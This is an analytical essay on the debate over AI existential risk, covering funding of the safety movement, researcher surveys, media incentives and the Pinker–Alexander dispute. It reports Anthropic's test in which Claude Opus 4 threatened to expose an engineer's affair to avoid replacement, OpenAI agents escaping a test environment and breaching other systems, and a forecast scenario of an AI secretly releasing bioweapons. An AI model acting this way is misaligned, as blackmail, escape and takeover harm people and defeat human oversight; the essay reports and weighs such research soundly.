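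The primer's best evidence concerns the press. A Guardian editor reported that an article on worst cases for AI had drawn five times as many readers as one on best cases, which gives newspapers a reason to print more about worst cases. The primer also cites interviews with early signers of the 2023 letter calling for a pause, most of whom did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described, so readers who took the signatures as a count of people afraid of extinction were misled. But much of the primer is a collection of the most alarming essays its authors could find, which can't show how typical those essays were. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites early work on British headlines that swung between promises of solving society's problems and warnings of imminent danger. That fits Weiss-Blatt's complaint about extremes,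 but the headlines exaggerated AI's benefits as well as its dangers.

### Following the money

Donors in effective altruism, a movement to do the most good per dollar or hour, have paid for much of the work on AI existential risk. In December 2023, in Techdirt's *2023*, Weiss-Blatt put this funding at half a billion dollars since 2014. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Weiss-Blatt used figures from the funders' own websites and public donation databases, and left out grants for nearer problems such as privacy and jobs.

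Her figures for individual organizations are less reliable. She wrote that Elon Musk supplied nearly 90 percent of the funding for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter. That matches the institute's 2021 budget as she had reported it in April, with the Musk Foundation giving 3.5 million of 4 million euros, or 87.5 percent. But the 2024 primer shows that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, then donated $665.8 million in a joke currency called Shiba Inu. Musk's 3.5 million euros is less than 1 percent of that, so the 90 percent figure was badly out of date when she published it.

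She also wrote that Open Philanthropy provided over 90 percent of the Center for AI Safety's funding. The center published the one-sentence statement on extinction. The primer calls Open Philanthropy only the center's primary funder in 2022, and cites the foundation's own grant page. That wording is safer, because calculating a percentage would also require the center's total income.

Weiss-Blatt later put the total at "over $1 billion". In a post preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she explained that two summaries of the public data, which gave $500 million and $883 million, had omitted the Future of Life Institute's $665 million. Adding it brought the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. But these totals combine a gift that one institute received with grants that other funders paid out, so they roughly measure the money available to the cause and overstate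 the amount spent on it.

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist whom Weiss-Blatt quotes, said the half a billion dollars in grants could have saved 100,000 lives, which follows if preventing a death from malaria costs about $5,000. That is a serious objection if AI poses no danger. But if AI could cause extinction, the grants might save more lives than malaria prevention would. One hundred thousand people are one 80,000th of the world's eight billion, so the grants would save more lives in expectation if they lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 80,000, though nobody knows whether they did.

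The sum is tiny beside the industry's spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, so half a billion dollars over a decade equals about 0.12 percent of what they spent in that one year. Spending on data centers is different from spending on propaganda, and a small sum can have a large effect in a field with few other funders. Still, the comparison makes it hard to portray the donors as the dominant financial power in AI.

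In April 2026 Weiss-Blatt reviewed a documentary about a father-to-be who asks experts whether AI will end the world. She complains in Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026) that the film gives baseless claims the same standing as expert opinion. Tristan Harris appears in the film as a voice between the two camps. Weiss-Blatt notes that his Center for Humane Technology had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. Viewers should have been told about the grant because its stated purpose undermines his role as a neutral guide, though it doesn't settle whether what he said was true.

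Her harshest accusation is that effective altruism deceived its own recruits. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, she collects forum posts in which leading members recommend global poverty as the movement's public face while regarding existential risk as more important. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered only insofar as it drew people into "the actual plot". Some of these posts describe a recruiting strategy, and several members she quotes were uneasy about it. But the posts are awkward evidence for "Panic-as-a-Business", because people who hid their fear of AI to avoid putting off donors were not using that fear to raise money. The posts suggest that they already believed in the danger when that belief was still embarrassing.

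### The survey of AI researchers

People who warn about AI often cite a survey in which the typical researcher gives a 5 percent chance of human extinction or something as bad. AI Impacts, a research group with funding from effective altruists, runs the survey. In the 2023 round, it contacted about 20,000 researchers who had published at leading venues, and 2,778 answered.

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Weiss-Blatt said that more and more people were reconsidering "letting effective altruism set the agenda". Other critics in the article objected to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part after reading the questions. He said many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and some told respondents to assume that people would eventually build a machine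 able to outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven, who took part and regretted it, objected that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face noted that the organizers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered the statistical complaints in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The organizers had randomly assigned each respondent one of three wordings of the question about extinction, so only a fraction answered any given wording. Some critics had wrongly inferred that the rest skipped it. One wording asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at any time, another about the same outcome within 100 years, and a third about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI. About 95 percent of respondents answered one of them, and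 the median answer was 5 or 10 percent for every wording.

The response rate is a harder problem, because only 15 percent of those contacted took part, and the median would be too high if worried researchers were keener to answer. Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that people who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5 percent. This is good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the result. But the answers from people who had thought so little about the subject also make the median less informative, because a guess by someone who has barely considered a question is a poor guide to the answer.

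Even if every researcher who ignored the invitation would have said zero, roughly 1,400 published researchers put the chance at 5 percent or more. That refutes the claim that nobody who understands the technology is worried, but it comes nowhere near establishing that the chance is 5 percent. Grace says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. She also mentions an experiment by other researchers in which people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when they were shown examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". She doubts that the effect would hold up widely, but it is a reason for caution about any such number.

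A rival survey led from University College London used open questions. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* gives the answer "our survey suggests not", and lists misinformation and job losses among the worries that researchers named. Grace notes that this survey was 53 percent larger than hers but had a response rate of only 4 percent. The two results are compatible, because a researcher whose first worry is fake news may still, when asked, put the chance of extinction at 5 percent. Grace's questionnaire measures such estimates, but headlines about it can easily suggest that extinction is researchers' main worry. Her *FAQ* said the results of a 2024 round would be out "soon".

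### The blackmail experiment

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had used blackmail in a test. Researchers placed the model in a fictional company and gave it emails showing that another system would soon replace it and that the engineer replacing it was having an affair (Fortune, 2025). In most runs, the model threatened to expose the affair. Anthropic then tested other companies' models in similar scenarios, and NextDraft's *Opus Won* quotes blackmail rates of up to 96 percent.

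In *The AI Doc*, the director asks whether anyone taught the model to do this. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, answers that it learned to "on its own". Weiss-Blatt calls that misleading. She writes that the researchers put strong pressure on the model and tried hundreds of prompts before they got the result.

Anthropic had disclosed much of the design itself. *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* quotes the company's report, which states that the model's "only options were blackmail or accepting its replacement". The report also said that, given more options, the model strongly preferred ethical ones, such as sending pleas to decision-makers. So Weiss-Blatt is right that the film left out essential facts. Researchers refined the scenario until it produced blackmail, so the 96 percent rate is almost useless for estimating how often a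 model would blackmail anyone in an ordinary office.

The result still matters despite the engineering, because the model could have accepted its replacement and its makers had tried to train it to be harmless. An experiment of this kind can show that a behavior is possible. Palat, in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, reports the company's later explanation that the model had absorbed the behavior from stories about evil AI on the Internet. If that is correct, it gives some support to those who complain about such stories, but it also means that the model picked up a harmful habit that nobody at Anthropic intended to teach it.

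The Internet Governance Project (2026) argues that a safety researcher has to find danger, much as a doctoral student in statistical social science has to find a significant correlation, because a dull result attracts neither money nor front pages. According to a quotation on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the point of the blackmail exercise was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", which is a frank admission of a publicity motive. In another article, Fortune (2025) defended Anthropic's decision to publish as transparency and worried that a backlash would teach other companies to keep quiet. Both concerns can be valid. Researchers who want attention will select dramatic tests, so readers need to know how many undramatic ones they ran.

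### Influencers and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI risk, told an audience in Berkeley that his video on the experiment flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a word he based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. The video then drew 10 million views. He was speaking at the end of the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program for online creators, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The program required fellows to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society, from automation to catastrophe.

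Other groups pay for publicity more directly. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got about 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and early 2026, but 1.6 million for a single paid collaboration. It also sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science show that reached 1.8 million, although Green leans toward thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and has a planned budget of $100,000 a month, according to its application form.

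This is the best evidence for Weiss-Blatt's claim that organizations manufacture some of the alarm. A viewer who sees the same warning on five channels may think that five people reached it independently, when one donor paid for several of the warnings. But sponsorship is common in advocacy, and the Post reports that the donors had spent the previous decade mostly trying to persuade elite institutions before they turned to the general public.

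A group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety found that the public ranked extinction lowest among its worries about AI, below jobs and human relationships. In spring 2026, Weiss-Blatt herself wrote up a study under a headline, listed in Reletter's *AI PANIC*, saying that doomsday warnings neither concerned nor mobilized the public. By the sociologists' criteria, a moral panic needs widespread concern as well as people who promote it. If the public was as unconcerned as these findings suggest, the donors had tried to start a panic but had not yet succeeded.

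David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, drew a stronger conclusion from Weiss-Blatt's research. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November 2025 he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and its "propaganda money". As proof he cited polling in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents but only 39 percent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Stanford's AI Index reported the same two figures in 2025, along with 40 percent for Canada and 36 percent for the Netherlands. Sacks would need to explain why people in those two countries, which had far fewer of these grants, were just as doubtful as Americans.

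### Replies to the argument from funding

In response, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that AI had enormous potential but also posed "unprecedented risks", a view that leaders of both parties shared. This barely addressed Weiss-Blatt's figures, which the foundation had no reason to deny, since she took most of them from its own published grants.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied to her more directly in the same article. He said that the hundreds of university groups, nonprofits and blogs on her map of the movement were more fragmented and "less sinister" than she and Sacks portrayed them. He added that most people fear cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the fears that the billionaires fund. Weiss-Blatt maintains that the movement is "a top down one" and has no grassroots.

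Weiss-Blatt notes an exception in Stop AI, a small protest group in the San Francisco area that consisted of volunteers and, unlike much of the movement, had no money from effective altruist billionaires. Her Techdirt article *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, from December 2025, describes how one of the group's founders renounced nonviolence, assaulted another member and caused OpenAI to lock down its offices. She argues that talk of imminent doom can push vulnerable people toward violence, and the case supports her, although the group expelled him and alerted the police and the AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton is a different kind of exception, because he left a well-paid position at Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger.

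Adelstein's main point was that when some wealthy people agree that a risk is serious, that "isn't an argument against it". Thinking otherwise commits the genetic fallacy. Funding does affect how much weight a warning deserves when the listener has only the speaker's word for it. Suppose you put the chance of a danger at 5 percent, and a funded researcher would report danger 90 percent of the time if it were real and 80 percent of the time if it were not. The report should raise your estimate only to about 5.6 percent. If a researcher without that incentive would also report a real danger 90 percent of the time, but would raise a false alarm only 30 percent of the time, the same report should raise your estimate to about 14 percent. The incentive makes the warning almost no evidence of danger, but it gives you no reason to lower your estimate below 5 percent. When a researcher offers an argument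 or a repeatable experiment, others can check it without trusting anyone.

Money could also bias the researchers toward reassurance, since a researcher whose salary comes from Anthropic stock has a reason to play down the dangers of Anthropic's models. Moskovitz and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, two of the movement's largest donors, were early investors in Anthropic, and much more money may soon come from AI companies' shares. Pirate Wires (2026) expects the companies' stock-market listings to free well over $100 billion for philanthropy. The Bull Moose Project, a campaign group, predicts in *The $43 Billion Machine* that Anthropic's founders will use their share to fund opponents of the Trump administration's AI policy. Some people inside the movement worry about its ties to the companies. In Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, from July 2026, the policy writer Anton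 Leicht urges AI-safety groups to diversify their funding before the new money arrives. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who warns of catastrophe, told the Post that many of his allies risked being "too cozy with AI companies" to propose anything that would hurt them much.

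## The public alarm of September 2026 and Pinker's dispute with Scott Alexander

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the company and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, cites a Bloomberg count of more than 150 million views. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and said he no longer had anything to gain from inflating the company's value.

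Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, proposed a ban on superintelligence and invited senators to a briefing on AI's dangers, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. A Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

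More senior people had said much the same before and reached far fewer readers. Lichtenberg (2026) compares the view counts in a Fortune article, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which accused the company of neglecting safety, drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, his warning that "the world is in peril" drew about 1 million in two days. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days, more than 16 times Leike's total.

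Lichtenberg thinks the timing made the difference. Polls first showed majority opposition to data centers in February and March 2026, and by September 77 percent of respondents in one survey worried that electricity rates would rise. Coxon was addressing people who already disliked the industry. OpenAI's agents had also escaped their test environment in July, after which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support ways of slowing development.

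### Did the alarm fit a moral panic?

The alarm was certainly volatile, as the sociologists' definition requires. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026) describes how the open letters and warnings of 2023 had given way to people using AI to plan their children's birthday parties. Six months later, extinction was on the evening news. But alarm can also change suddenly when the evidence does, and between March and September AI agents had broken into another company's systems.

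Lichtenberg also considers a less flattering explanation, the "availability cascade" described by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People tend to judge a danger by how easily it comes to mind. When one person voices a fear, others find it easier to imagine and repeat it, and each repetition makes it seem more plausible to the next listener. This happens whether the original warning is true or false, so the reach of Coxon's post can't show whether he was right.

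In a related model, the information cascade, people copy each other for sensible reasons. Suppose a danger has a 50 percent chance of being real, and each person has a private hint that is right 70 percent of the time. They speak in turn. If the first two say "danger", a third person whose own hint points to safety should still agree with them, because two hints outweigh one. The same is true of everyone after that, so later speakers add no information. The first two hints both point to danger 49 percent of the time if the danger is real and 9 percent of the time if it is not. A listener should therefore put the probability that the danger is real at about 84 percent after the first two speakers, and should not raise it however many more agree.

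By this reasoning, Coxon's 100 million views are much weaker evidence than the statements of a few people with knowledge of their own. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees at AI developers were generally more worried. These employees are better placed than the public to judge, but colleagues who share an office and read the same essays don't form their opinions independently.

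In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental costs, and LaCroix, a philosopher, apply Stanley Cohen's model of moral panics to AI. They find the usual pattern of sensational coverage, public anxiety and demands for exceptional rules, but also two departures. The alarm about AI comes from the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of the leading laboratories, whereas in Cohen's cases it came from outsiders such as politicians and editors. It is also directed at an imagined superhuman version of commercial software rather than at a marginal group of people. Luccioni and LaCroix conclude that the alarm works as marketing, because saying that a product could destroy civilization implies that it is powerful.

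Coxon's case fits the marketing theory poorly, since he quit and gave up his shares. Hubinger's statement also fits it poorly, because Anthropic was weeks from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion and would not obviously benefit from a senior employee saying it had no plan for controlling its future products. Axios reports that many people nonetheless saw his post as either a blunder or calculated fear marketing.

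The second departure is also less clear than the paper suggests, because people became targets too. Coxon's opponents spread false claims about how long he had worked at Anthropic and called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. In *The cult of AI armageddon*, Stock (2026) reports a growing suspicion that the worry about misaligned machines is a "psyop", and describes effective altruists as having a code that permits the occasional lie for the greater good. Cohen called the villains in a moral panic "folk devils", and in September the term fit the people raising the alarm at least as well as it fit the machines.

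Luccioni and LaCroix's diagnosis also depends on their view that the existential risk is "inflated", which Hubinger's estimate contradicts.

### Marcus, Ball and AlgorithmWatch

The skeptics who responded to Coxon made different claims. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, rejected Coxon's forecast but defended Coxon himself. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, says Coxon was well placed to report what people inside the laboratories believe, and that at least some companies really do hold those beliefs. He accepts that AI already does harm and that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually. He objects to the step from superintelligence to extinction, because he has never seen a convincing explanation of how a hostile superintelligence would kill every human being.

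This is a good objection to a forecast of extinction by 2030, because killing billions of people scattered over the planet is much harder than defeating their governments. It has less force against AI existential risk as a whole, which includes a permanent loss of human control that most people could survive.

Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, argues from a different incident, in which an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people. He thinks the real danger is mundane and that the laboratories make it worse by fixating on a coming "machine god". Like Marcus, he accepts that AI is dangerous and disputes only the kind of danger.

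Others concentrated on who benefits. The science writer Philip Ball calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed on the public. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he complains that journalists barely examined where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and assumed that the people who make a technology must know best. This criticism of the coverage is fair, because skill at training models does not make someone an authority on biological weapons, war or politics, and most routes to extinction involve at least one of these.

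AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that monitors automated decision-making, had made a stronger accusation in April, five months before Coxon resigned. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers, who from 1953 fended off regulation by asking for more research into the harms of their products. He argues that AI executives instead point to enormous future harms, which make present ones such as discrimination and deepfakes look small. His main evidence is timing. Executives called for a pause in March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and none of them paused. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission repeated the warning of extinction and praised voluntary rules, and she later pushed to weaken the Act.

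The sequence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the first event caused the last. The final AI Act also imposed duties that weren't in the Commission's original proposal on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, so if the companies talked about extinction to escape regulation, they failed in that respect.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who takes AI existential risk seriously, replied to these arguments in October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026). He points out that Dario Amodei was already discussing the danger from superintelligence in 2013, when OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist and Amodei had no job in technology. Alexander also cites the 2024 round of Katja Grace's survey, in which more than half of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. These respondents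 may not be typical of their field, but most had no financial stake in promoting an AI company.

This is strong evidence that the warnings are sincere and that the companies did not invent them. But it doesn't justify Alexander's conclusion that every story about corporate motives is "clearly false". A company can profit from a fear that its founder has held since 2013. In Bruce Yandle's model, the Baptists are useful to the bootleggers because they are sincere.

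### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Kayser-Bril, Luccioni and LaCroix claim that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is causing now. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this claim in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that these effects distract from real harms today.

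Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for the first premise. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the growing fear. That explanation also weakens Marcus's claim that investors "toss in billions more" whenever someone warns that AI will kill everyone. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and tobacco and energy companies did so while playing down their risks. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

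They also deny that attention is always a fixed sum, though they concede some trade-offs. For instance, a laboratory that spends its effort removing bias from training data may be doing nothing about extinction. They seem right that the argument is "largely unsupported" by the evidence they consider. But one of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, and a few laws passed in 2023 and 2024 can't show what lawmakers would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

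An experiment by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, described in the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), is better suited to that question. People who were exposed to stories about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. This counts against the idea that individuals have a fixed supply of worry. It doesn't show whether a parliament with a crowded calendar or a foundation with a limited budget behaves the same way, and those are the cases Luccioni and LaCroix care about most.

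### The challenge and the charge of personal attacks

On September 20 Alexander challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate, complaining that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous". Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, published in the online magazine Quillette. He wrote that formal debates with an audience vote are a spectator sport that rewards clever insults. The 2023 Munk Debate, which LeCun's side won on a three-point shift in the audience vote, supports his point. Alexander conceded that debates are bad for finding the truth.

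Alexander had also accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that people fear AI because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that they should be laughed out of the room. Pinker apologized for any unintended offense and said he had never called Alexander names. He stood by calling most doom scenarios "preposterous" and argued that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

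That distinction is sound, but it doesn't cover everything Pinker had written. In a passage that the blog Marginal Revolution published as *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he said the community worried about AI shared a "bad epistemic habit" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist movements. He supported the charge by saying that its members pile one doubtful assumption on another, but he was still criticizing a group of people and how they think. Saying that he never insulted Alexander also doesn't answer the complaint that he promoted other people's insults. Alexander was hardly gentler. In his reply of October 6, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and joked that he had proposed a debate only because California law forbids duels.

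### Intelligence and past predictions

Pinker first argues that an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He says believers in doom instead treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine.

Alexander answers that he needs no theory of intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, a later model will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the models will pass humans. He expects progress to level off eventually but sees no good reason why it would do so just below human ability. He adds that abilities tend to be correlated. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates,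 and the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.

Alexander then turns to Pinker's past predictions about AI. In 2022 the two joined an email debate about GPT-3, which could not reliably work out how many trophies are on a table after you put down two and add another. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and says Pinker guessed they would not. GPT-4 solved the trophy problem easily. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI at the time could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." By the time of Alexander's letter, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

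Alexander wins this part of the argument, because Pinker repeatedly took current failures as signs of lasting limits, and those limits disappeared within a few years. But Alexander is a little unfair when he says that Pinker thought further progress implausible at every stage, since doubting exponential improvement is not the same as predicting no improvement.

The record of these models bears much less on Pinker's point that knowledge requires experiment. A machine can check a mathematical proof by computation alone, which helps explain why AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics, but it cannot test a new virus that way. Pinker opened his long reply in November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), with a scenario from "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In it, an AI secretly releases a dozen biological weapons, kills almost everyone within hours and hunts down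 the survivors with drones. A real AI would have to test such weapons, and tests take time and might attract attention. That makes the plan harder but not impossible, since the AI in the story first spends years running factories and laboratories with human approval.

### Probabilities, goals and the power supply

Pinker put that scenario under the heading "Really? Really?", the question Alexander had wanted to ask after each of Pinker's sentences on stage. Pinker notes that when the scenario was published in April 2025, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year, and that 2027 was six weeks away as he wrote. This is slightly misleading, because 2027 was their most likely year for AI to reach human level, and the killing in the passage he quotes happens in mid-2030. Pinker does mention that their median forecasts were later. A scenario this detailed is also bound to be wrong in most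 of its details, which makes it easy to ridicule, but those errors are weak evidence about the general danger.

Alexander has put the probability of human extinction from AI between one in five and one in three. Pinker calls such estimates "moods with decimal points", according to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard (Robbins, 2026). The published figures support his criticism, because they concern different outcomes over different periods and nobody can check them against past extinctions. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) reports that Geoffrey Hinton has suggested a 10 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, but said in April 2024 that he actually thought the existential threat was above 50 percent. Amodei's 25 percent is for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Daniel Kokotajlo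 says about 80 percent.

Yet an estimate can be vague without being low. Someone who can't tell whether the risk is 10 or 50 percent still has good reason to worry, and someone who rejects all such numbers has no basis for saying that the risk is close to zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) quotes respondents whose opinions diverge widely. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one said that "there is no evidence", while another said the biggest risk was that people rule out catastrophe as impossible. Axios explains that inside a laboratory, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas the public hears it as a safety alarm. Both readings are reasonable, because that much uncertainty about safety is itself a reason for alarm.

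The two men also disagreed about goals. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argued, like LeCun, that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that a machine clever enough to conquer the world would be clever enough to understand what its makers meant. His favorite target is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything, including people, into them. By Robbins's account, Alexander believes that a machine can have goals its builders never intended. That answers Pinker's argument about understanding, because a machine may understand exactly what its makers wanted and still do what its training rewarded. How often such goals would lead to a struggle for power is as uncertain here as in LeCun's dispute with Stuart Russell.

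Pinker is also reassured that AI depends on people to make its chips and generate its electricity. Alexander expects people to hand over this work voluntarily. Swoboda and colleagues reject a similar argument, saying that a superintelligence could earn money and manipulate people into supplying what it needs. Their reply assumes the extraordinary abilities that Pinker doubts, but Alexander's requires only that companies keep giving AI more to do because it is profitable. Pinker is right that no AI could currently survive without human workers, but this safeguard weakens as people automate factories and power plants.

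Pinker once had a simpler answer to the idea of an all-powerful, tamperproof "Doomsday Computer": "don't build one". Coxon complained that companies are racing to build something close to it, and that no single company can stop the race by dropping out. Robbins writes that Pinker and Alexander both consider AI dangerous, favor regulation and oppose banning it. But if alignment research fails, Alexander would accept a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours, which would put Pinker's old advice into law.
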